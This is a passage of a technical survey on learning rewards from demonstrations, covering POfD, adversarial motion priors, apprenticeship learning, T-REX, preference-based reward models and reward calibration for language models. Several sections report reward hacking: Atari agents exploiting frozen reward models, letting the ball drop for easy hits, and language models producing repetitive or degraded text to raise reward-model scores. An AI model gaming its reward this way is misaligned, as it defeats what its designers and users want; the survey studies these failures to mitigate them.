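Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, arrived at nearly the same reward from a different direction. They wanted to help an agent explore when the task reward is rare and the demonstrations are few and poor. Their method, POfD, maximizes the return minus a penalty, which is a weight $\lambda_1$ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. A discriminator estimates the divergence, and the agent trains on

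$$r' = r - \lambda_1 \ln(1 - D(s,a))$$

They describe this as dynamic reward shaping because the added reward changes as the discriminator learns. The added reward isn't potential-based, so it may change which policy is best.

Their theory gives a different guarantee. If the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by some margin early in training, staying close to the demonstrator increases the guaranteed improvement from each policy update. Once the agent has caught up, this argument no longer applies, but the penalty remains. Unlike a KL penalty, it has an upper limit, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it, can't exceed $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ for probability distributions. Once the agent's behaviour has nothing in common with the demonstrator's, moving further away adds no penalty. A large enough task reward can therefore always outweigh the demonstrations,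 whether the agent earns it through a better strategy or an exploit.

Kang and colleagues tested this with deliberately bad demonstrations. For most tasks, they stopped training an agent early and recorded one of its attempts. POfD then learned from this single recording and a rare reward, such as one point each time a simulated body had moved forward by a set distance. The table compares POfD with an agent trained on the original, detailed reward. All scores use the detailed reward.

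| Task | Demonstration | Trained on detailed reward | POfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Walker2d | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

POfD scored at least two and a half times as much as its demonstration on all four tasks. Its lead over the agent with the detailed reward is less certain, because that lead clearly exceeds the variation between attempts only on Walker2d. GAIL and the replay method of Vecerik and colleagues tended to settle at the level of the poor demonstration, and neither reached it on the humanoid. The agent with only the rare reward mostly learned nothing.

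GAIL never receives the task reward, so its failure to improve is expected. The replay method does receive it, but a single recording gives it very little to replay. The demonstrations in this experiment came from an agent trained on the detailed reward, so even a poor demonstration already moved in a direction that this reward favours. Real applications may lack this advantage, for example when the demonstrator is a person with bad habits.

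### A style learned from many clips

DeepMimic follows one clip at a time, or whichever of several clips the character currently matches best. This worked for a set of walks and turns, but mixing very different movements could lead the agent to imitate only some of them. To learn from larger collections, *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a discriminator as an adversarial motion prior. The discriminator estimates whether a transition from one state to the next could have come from the collection, without matching it to a particular clip. It isn't given the character's goal, so the task reward specifies what to do and the discriminator how to move.

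The discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the agent's, and the agent's style reward is

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

A discriminator output of 1 gives a reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. The squared loss was meant to avoid the very weak gradients that GAIL's usual loss provides when the discriminator is confident. AMP also penalizes the discriminator when small changes in recorded movements sharply change its output. Without this penalty, training fluctuated and the results had visible flaws.

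Task and style each had a weight of 0.5. In one task, the character had to follow a changing direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. The score is the fraction of the maximum task return:

| Clips in the collection | Task return |
|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

With the mixed collection, the character walked at low speeds, jogged at medium ones and ran at high ones, although no one specified which clips it should use. Characters trained only on walking clips never ran, so they missed the higher target speeds, while those trained only on running clips couldn't slow down enough to match the lower ones. The task reward favoured changing gait in both cases, but the style reward outweighed it. This is clear evidence that an imitation reward can keep an agent within the range of its demonstrations.

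Peng and colleagues also showed that more varied demonstrations can widen this range. A character trained on clips of walking and clips of punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it, though no clip showed both. When the clips included people getting up, a character that fell forward would tuck into a roll to get back on its feet sooner, a move nobody had demonstrated.

The added freedom makes imitation less precise. When the task was to reproduce a single clip, DeepMimic's tracking had a lower average pose error than AMP on 18 of 20 movements. AMP tended to get stuck on the front flip, where the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Tracking methods can end an episode when the character departs too far from the clip, but AMP has no particular clip to compare it with. An agent trained with AMP can also imitate only a small part of a large collection and leave out movements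 that would suit the task better, so adding clips doesn't guarantee that the agent will use them.

### Humanoid robots

Researchers have since adopted adversarial motion priors for physical humanoid robots. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) justifies this with the argument DeepMimic made for simulated characters, that reinforcement learning alone needs extensive reward design and still often produces unnatural movement. It adds that engineers can see when the robot departs from the reference movement and investigate the cause.

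These systems still need someone to choose the weights. *PhysHSI* (2025), which trains humanoids to interact with objects, uses a weighted sum of a task reward, a style reward from a discriminator, and a term that discourages excessive joint forces and speeds. *DAMP* (2026) balances task and style rewards for walking by dynamically interpolating between them.

Other researchers have replaced the discriminator with a generative motion prior, which *RuN* (2025) describes as a model that learns from human movement and then stays fixed while the robot trains. The model generates a reference movement for the robot to follow, so the target is as specific as in DeepMimic but isn't limited to one recorded clip. Because the model is fixed, the standard of comparison doesn't shift during training, unlike a discriminator's. According to *RuN*, this approach produces more natural and stable movement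 than adversarial priors, but the robot still has to learn imitation, balance and the task all at once.

### A reward from one video

For manipulation, a camera recording can provide the reward without measuring joint angles or object positions. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm this way from a single demonstration. A fixed image-recognition network converts each camera frame into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the frames look.

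Comparing single frames is unreliable, because a gripper can look much the same on the way to an object as on the way back. ReGIL therefore compares the robot's last few frames with a segment of the recording. It aligns the two using dynamic time warping, which works even if one sequence progresses faster. The reward is the negative of the total distance after alignment, divided by the number of frames. In simulation, this worked much better than a single-frame reward. It was also better than aligning whole attempts on some tasks and about as good on others.

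However, the reward doesn't depend on progress. Under the formula, a robot that stays exactly where the recording begins gets the best possible reward, since all its frames match the recording's first frame. The rest of the method therefore has to keep the robot moving. Early in training, the robot replays the actions from the matching part of the recording. ReGIL saves the successful attempts, and a cloning term trains the policy on them. The weight on this term shrinks over time, but the visual reward stays. The objective contains no task reward, but someone or something still has to decide which early attempts succeeded.

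Zhang and colleagues gave a physical robot arm less than an hour per task to learn to reach a position, insert an object and open something. The last column gives the success rate when they moved the target from where it was in the recording.

| Method | Same target position | Varied target position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Visual reward and cloning, without replayed actions | 61.7% | 45.0% |
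| Replayed actions and cloning, without the visual reward | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| Full method | 96.7% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement came from replaying the demonstrated actions and cloning the attempts that succeeded. Training on the visual reward made no difference when the target stayed in place. When the target varied, it raised success by about 12 percentage points, but the researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.144, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

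## Matching the demonstrator when the reward is unknown or learned

An imitation reward favours behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's, whether or not the resemblance matters for the task. Sometimes a designer can list what matters but can't say how much each item counts. Drivers, for example, trade off speed, safety and choice of lane, but few could write down the weights they use. An agent can do almost as well as a good driver without knowing these weights if it matches the driver on every item.

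### Matching features instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state, such as whether the car is in the right lane. The weights $w$ are unknown, but their absolute values sum to at most 1. Adding up the discounted features over an attempt gives the policy's feature expectations:

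$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If $\mu_E$ stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, the difference between the two returns is

$$\begin{aligned} |w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| &\le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \\ &\le \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of $w$ can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. A policy whose features are within 0.05 of the demonstrator's therefore earns within 0.05 of the demonstrator's return for any such weights. Matching the occupancy measure would also guarantee this, but it requires matching a number for every state and action instead of one for every feature.

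Suppose the demonstrator spends 80% of the time in the right lane and 60% at full speed, and the agent spends 76% and 63%. We multiply the sums by $1-\gamma$ to turn them into averages per step. The distance between the demonstrator's averages and the agent's is $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.05$. If both features have a weight of 0.5, the demonstrator earns 0.70 per step and the agent 0.695. If the weight on speed is −0.5 instead, they earn 0.10 and 0.065. When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the agent falls short by at most 0.04, which happens when the reward depends only on the lane.

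To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng choose the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats all the agent's policies so far by the largest margin, train a new policy on that reward, and repeat until the margin is small. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes these weights as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the agent, which is also what the discriminator does in GAIL. The final weights need not be the true ones, since the bound depends only on the features. The number of demonstrations the theory requires grows slightly faster than the number of features but doesn't depend on the number of states.

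In a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, although a person picked the final policy from the roughly 30 it produced. It learned to hit as many cars as possible as readily as it learned to drive carefully, because its objective is to match the demonstrator. If the demonstrator spends 80% of the time in the right lane, a policy that spends 90% there is as far from matching as one that spends 70%, even if the right lane is always better.

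### What a missing feature costs

Suppose the demonstrator also never drives too close to the car ahead, but no feature records this. The true weights are 0.25 for the right lane, 0.25 for full speed and −0.5 for driving too close. An agent that matches the first two features as above but drives too close 40% of the time earns about 0.20 less per step than the demonstrator, and the two recorded features account for less than 0.003 of that. Abbeel and Ng show that the rest of the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features fail to explain in any state, so the bound is reassuring only if the features leave out nothing important.

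Less obviously, the missing feature may be a function of one already included. The algorithm may return a mixture of policies, with the agent picking one at random at the start of each attempt. If the demonstrator always drives at 50 km/h, an agent that drives at 30 in half its attempts and at 70 in the other half has the same average speed. But if danger is proportional to the square of the speed, the agent's driving is more dangerous on average, because its average squared speed is 2,900 and the demonstrator's is 2,500. Adding the square of the speed as a feature would rule out this mixture.

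### Doing better without knowing the weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions, so the agent does almost as well as the demonstrator and also almost as badly. To remove the upper limit, they assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. After reversing the sign of the bad ones, all weights are at least zero, and we can scale them to sum to 1. The agent then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator:

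$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w \left[w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right]$$

This is a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the weights that are worst for the agent. The agent can guarantee at least zero by copying the demonstrator. In the driving example, a policy with 85% in the right lane and 70% at full speed improves on the demonstrator by 0.05 and 0.10, so it gains at least 0.05 under any weights. A policy with 70% in the right lane and 95% at full speed might gain more, but it would lose 0.10 if only the lane mattered, so the agent chooses the first policy.

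If the designer isn't sure whether speed is good, they can include it twice, once with each sign. The opponent can then penalize any departure from the demonstrator's speed. If the designer does this for every feature, $v^*$ is zero and the agent goes back to matching the demonstrator.

Syed and Schapire tested both methods in their own driving simulator, where speed was a good feature, and collisions and leaving the road were bad ones. The table shows speed and collisions per second.

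| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Feature matching | Game-theoretic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 | Fast, 1.1 | Fast, 0.5 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 | Slow, 2.23 | Medium, 0 |
| None | – | – | Medium, 0 |

With the terrible demonstrator, the agent drove just as it did with no demonstrator, so its good driving came from the signs of the features. The agent collided more often with the fast demonstrator than with none. The true reward might depend on speed alone, so an agent that must never do worse than a fast driver has to drive fast too, even if it crashes more often.

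### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody can easily list the features that matter in an Atari game when the input is a screen full of pixels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, instead trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two short clips of play a person would prefer. The agent never received the game's score. If the model's predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, it predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

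$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the person's choices.

The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone with DQfD, the Q-learning algorithm with a margin loss, and then plays. An annotator compares pairs of clips from this play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the reward model trains on these comparisons. The agent then trains on the demonstrations again, with rewards from the model. In each of the 500 iterations that follow, the agent plays 100,000 steps, the annotator compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at the paper's rate of 750 per hour. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score replaced the annotator.

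The agent uses the demonstrations as in ordinary DQfD. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also used them to train the reward model. They paired each clip from the agent's earliest play with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 comparisons without any work for the annotator. The early agent usually plays badly, so most of these labels are correct even if the demonstrator is mediocre.

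The next table compares agents that used these automatic labels with DQfD agents trained on the real score.

| Game | Best human game | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 |
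| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents with a learned reward clearly beat the best human game only in Enduro and Pong, where the human player was weak. They did surprisingly well compared with DQfD, considering that the annotator judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The worst failure was in Seaquest, where the agent has to bring its submarine to the surface for air but never learned to. This was partly because a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

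Demonstrations were most useful in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because the annotator had no useful behavior to compare. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, helped a lot. Demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The demonstrations also lowered scores in Enduro. Gradually removing the margin loss fixed this but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on that loss. The automatic labels helped in three of the games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human player never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it.

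### When the reward model stops learning

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. No agent did significantly better this way, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier because the agent doesn't have to wait for it to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse. They learned behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

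When feedback continues, the annotator sees an exploit like this in the clips once the agent uses it often, and marks it as worse than normal play. The reward model is then trained to give it less reward. Scores still dipped at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the agents recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

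That result reflects the reward model's mistakes more than the annotator's, because the simulated annotator always judged by the real score. When people compared the clips, some problems persisted despite continued feedback. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. They also mislabelled 5 to 10% of the pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. More feedback of the same kind would teach the model the annotators' preferences more accurately, but it wouldn't bring those preferences closer to the score.

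### A reward that points past the demonstrator

A ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best contains information about how to improve. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses it to look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning looks for one that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. The paper's method, T-REX, trains a reward model with the same formula as Ibarz and colleagues, but it takes the pairs of clips from the demonstrations and counts the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. The agent then trains on this reward alone. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. A ranking of 12 demonstrations supplies at most 66 comparisons between whole demonstrations, but T-REX can cut thousands of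 pairs of clips from them.

Suppose three recordings of a simulated runner, ranked from worst to best, show it covering 1, 2 and 3 metres. A reward of one point per metre fits the ranking, and an agent trained on it would try to cover 10 metres. But if the runner also leaned further forward each time, a reward for leaning forward fits the ranking equally well, and the best policy under that reward is to fall over. In the ten-choice task, ranking doesn't help beyond the demonstrations. If the best recording gets only the first seven choices right, the ranking gives no information about the eighth.

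Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. They took demonstrations from an agent at different points in its training and ranked them by their real scores. In a further test, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared videos of the same demonstrations. The table shows the best of three runs in each case.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human comparisons | Human accuracy |
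|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Its demonstrations left a lot of room for improvement, since the ones Ibarz and colleagues used scored 38 times as high on average. T-REX still scored higher than their agents in Q*bert and Seaquest.

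However, a high score doesn't prove that the reward model learned what matters. Brown and colleagues compared its predictions with the real scores for play much better than the demonstrations. They agreed well in five games but less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Pong, the model gave higher rewards to long matches that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, where T-REX had its most impressive result, the agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. It happened to earn points in the real game, but a model that extrapolates this poorly could just as easily have rewarded something useless.

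The results with novice human players were also mixed. T-REX beat the best of them in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,600 for the best human game, and less than half the best human score in Ms. Pac-Man. On a simulated four-legged robot, T-REX travelled only 7.3 units, against 54.6 for the better set of demonstrations. It worked much better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where it learned to travel 46.9 units from demonstrations that reached at most 12.5. It still crawled as the demonstrator had, however, and an agent trained on the real reward travelled 199 units.

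Nobody has to rank the demonstrations if they come from a learner who is improving. When Brown and colleagues assumed that later attempts were better, most results on the simulated robots were about as good as with the true ranking. *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX loss in offline reinforcement learning and needs a ranking for only some of the recordings.

### Learned rewards for language models

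*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives a practical reason for learning rewards from demonstrations in language models too. Programs can check answers for only a limited set of tasks, and human comparisons are expensive and often ambiguous. Developers usually clone demonstrations directly (supervised fine-tuning), but this gives them no reward for judging the model's own answers.

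In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learn a reward for step-by-step reasoning. A discriminator trained only to separate expert solutions from the model's own could do so by style. To make it rely on differences in reasoning instead, the method counts the model's solutions as good if they reach the expert's final answer, and adds expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples.

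On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. That result used a reward only at the end of the solution; with a reward for every token, accuracy was 38.4%. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but only if we pick the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, which overstates its advantage. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no answer checker, but comparing final answers with a correct expert solution provides much the same information. If the expert's answer is wrong, the discriminator learns to favour that wrong answer.

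Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to named features. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and how harmless it is. A simple discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the model's answers, and its output is the reward. The squares allow the reward to peak at an intermediate value, such as the demonstrator's usual length, instead of always rising with the feature. PARED retrains the discriminator as the model changes and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

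The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children, so despite the title, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to imitate another model. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B to the original, excluding ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, and here the demonstration was used as the better answer in each pair.

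| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximizing helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% |
| Maximizing helpfulness and harmlessness without fine-tuning | 72.4% |

PARED's lead over DPO may be partly chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its lead over maximizing the two ratings is much clearer. After fine-tuning, maximizing the ratings made the answers worse, while training on what distinguished the demonstrations improved them. But a small set of features can still leave out something important, as in the driving example, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that using one doesn't prevent reward over-optimization.

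### Stop at the demonstrator's level, or go past it?

Whether to match the demonstrator or maximize the learned reward depends on how far we can trust that reward beyond the demonstrations. In Pong, the human player lost by eight points on average, so an agent that stopped at that level would have kept losing, while the agent that kept maximizing its learned reward won by 19. In Hero, maximizing a frozen reward model ruined the agent's play, even though the model came from a successful run. The agent's only signal was the predicted reward, which rose in both games, so the real score was needed to distinguish the success from the failure.

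Language models often have no such score to check against, so Rita and colleagues train the model to match the reward that a demonstration receives. This raises the question of whether an agent with an imperfect reward should aim for the demonstrator's level or try to exceed it.

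## Using a demonstration's score as the target

Researchers have repeatedly seen reward over-optimization in language models trained to maximize a reward model's score, which is a practical reason not to aim for the highest score.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with learned rewards, describes over-optimization as real progress towards the wrong goal. The model gets better at raising the reward model's score, but a higher score no longer reliably means more satisfied users. Typical results are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or rare tokens that the model repeats because they happen to raise the score.

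Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to maximize a smaller model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

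The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the whole gain is gone.

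Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although the first 2,000 or so comparisons hardly helped. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on pairs of answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from both findings.

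Newer models can fail badly too. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the small language model Gemma2-2B on the raw score of a reward model. After one pass through the data, a judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's in only 0.4% of comparisons. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily, so over-optimization isn't inevitable within a normal training run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists current remedies that include limits on the reward, stricter penalties and warning signs for when to stop training.

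### A target instead of a maximum

Rita and colleagues took their idea from robotics and games. They cite Schaal's early experiments, the Atari agent DQfD, robot manipulation work by Nair and colleagues and by Rajeswaran and colleagues, and SkiLD, which uses learned skills. The closest precedents are DeepMimic and Zhu and colleagues' work with a robot arm.

Both of those systems kept maximizing the task reward and added a term for resemblance. Reward calibration instead changes what the model does with the task reward:

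$$R_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = -\left[R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\right]^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's answer, $y_d$ the demonstration and $R$ the original reward. If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 1 gets a calibrated reward of $-(1-4)^2 = -9$, an answer that scores 4 gets 0, and an answer that scores 9 gets $-25$. Ordinary training would favour the answer that scores 9, but calibration gives it the lowest reward of the three.

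The demonstration's text affects training only through its score, so the model can write something quite different. The rest of the training is ordinary PPO without a KL penalty.

Comparing an answer's score with its demonstration's score also avoids relying on the absolute scale, which can shift between prompts. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt only has to get the differences between their scores right. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change any of its predictions. A score of 4 can therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, but the gap between an answer's score and its demonstration's stays meaningful.

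### What the objective asks for

Suppose the model's answers to one prompt have scores $S$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the demonstration scores $t$. We can write $S - t$ as $(S - m) + (m - t)$ and square it. The cross term disappears on average, because $S - m$ averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S-t)^2\right] = (m-t)^2 + v$$

The model thus loses reward if its average score is off target, and also if its scores vary. With a target of 4, a model that always scores 4 loses nothing. A model that scores 3 half the time and 5 the other half has the right average but loses 1 per answer. A model that alternates between 1 and 7 loses 9 per answer, losing as much for each 7 as for each 1.

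When the demonstration's score is the target, any two answers with the same score get the same reward, so the text can vary without penalty. An answer that earns 4 points with good content therefore gets the same reward as one that earns 4 points with confident phrasing. The model has no reason to push an exploit beyond the demonstration's score, but it may still use the exploit to reach that score. The score is the only feature the model has to match, in the terms of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

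Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, even on average. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, answers that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. Suppose a demonstration is 2 points better than the model's usual answers and scores 2 points higher. A model that reaches the same score by favouring its own high-scoring answers improves in quality by only about 1 point.

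Demonstrations for the same prompt can also have different scores, and the model's input doesn't show which one its output will be compared with. Suppose half of them score 2 and half score 6, and the penalty is the squared difference in scores. A model that always scores 4 is 2 points off every time, so its average penalty is 4. A model that scores 2 or 6 at random is 4 points off half the time, so its average penalty is 8. The best policy is therefore to aim for the demonstrations' average score rather than reproduce their variation.

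In the ten-choice task, a correct recording has a score of 1. The calibrated reward is then 0 for success and $-1$ for failure, so the correct sequence is still best. An exploit that scores 2 also gets $-1$, the same as failure. But if the recording contains one wrong choice, its score is 0, and the calibrated reward is 0 for every failure and $-1$ for success. Training then teaches the agent to fail, without favoring failures that are close to the correct sequence. A clone of the same recording would still make nine of the ten choices correctly.

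The example also shows that calibration doesn't help an agent find rare rewards. The score contains no information about which choices the demonstrator made, so an agent that starts from random play still needs about a million attempts to see a reward that differs from the rest. Calibration suits models that can already produce reasonable answers.

### Text that a model finds likely

Rita and colleagues ran three experiments on models with 7 billion parameters. In most of the results below, a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model judged quality by answering yes-or-no questions. At first it gave even the human-written texts very low marks, so for the Wikipedia and film-review tasks the researchers added a human example to each question. They acknowledge that the wording of the questions strongly affects the results and consider the judge useful mainly for detecting extreme failures.

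In the first experiment, Llama 2 had to continue Wikipedia articles from their first 64 tokens. The demonstrations were the articles' real continuations. The reward was the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the continuation. The text that maximizes this reward is not what people write, even though language models learn by predicting likely text.

| Continuations | Log-probability per token | Judged human-written |
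|---|---|---|
| Real articles | −1.95 | 73% |
| Original model | −2.28 | 20% |
| Maximizing the reward | −0.19 | 1% |
| Calibration | −1.94 | 33% |

A log-probability of −1.95 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%, and −0.19 to 83%. The maximizing model reached 83% by repeating itself, for example by copying the same few sentences over and over when the prompt described a historic stone house. The original model's text instead became less and less likely as it went on. Cloning the Wikipedia continuations barely changed this, which fits the earlier discussion of compounding errors. The calibrated model stayed near the human level even in texts much longer than the 320 tokens it could write in training.

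Calibration clearly prevented the collapse, but two thirds of the calibrated model's texts still failed to convince the judge. Likelihood is also a poor measure of truth. When continuing the text about the stone house, the calibrated model wrote that the building had hosted amateur fencing championships, which nothing in the prompt supports.

With the right sampling settings, the original model also reached a log-probability of −1.96 and convinced the judge 33% of the time, without any training. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and developers can make it favour likely tokens slightly more or exclude the least likely ones. Someone has to find the right settings, whereas calibration takes its target from the demonstrations. Still, this experiment is weak evidence that calibration improves the text.

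### Film reviews

In the second experiment, Llama 2 received the first ten tokens of a positive film review and had to finish it. The reward came from a small classifier that estimates how positive a review is, and the demonstrations were the original reviews. The judge decided whether each review was positive and whether a person had written it.

| Training | Average reward | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
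|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| No further training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Cloning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximizing the reward | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| The same, with a KL penalty of 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| The same, with a KL penalty of 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Calibration | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

These results are the best evidence for the method. Maximizing the classifier's score ruined the writing, while calibration made the reviews almost as reliably positive as the human ones and kept the writing as natural as before. Cloning used the same demonstrations but achieved much less, because it had no signal for what made a review positive.

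However, the KL penalty of 0.1 did slightly better than calibration on both of the judge's questions, and its reviews scored well above the human ones on the classifier. If the judge is right, the best stopping point was above the demonstrator's score. But the differences are small for such a rough judge, and the results give one figure per method with no range, so I would not read much into the order of the two methods.

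The stronger argument for calibration is that it needs less searching. Rita and colleagues could not have known in advance that 0.1 would work better than 0.3, and every value they tried required another training run. Calibration removes this choice, although they still tuned the learning rate and batch size for every method.

### Summaries that were too long

The third experiment used Alpaca, a version of the first Llama model trained to follow instructions, to summarize Reddit posts. For each of about 22,000 posts, annotators had compared two generated summaries, and the one they clearly preferred served as the demonstration. The reward model was trained on several sets of human preferences, including comparisons from this dataset. The table includes DPO because this task, unlike the other two, has the pairs of answers that DPO needs.

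| Training | Average reward | Tokens | Judged good | Judged human-written | Judged verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 80% | 41% |
| No further training | 0.45 | 115 | 56% | 94% | 89% |
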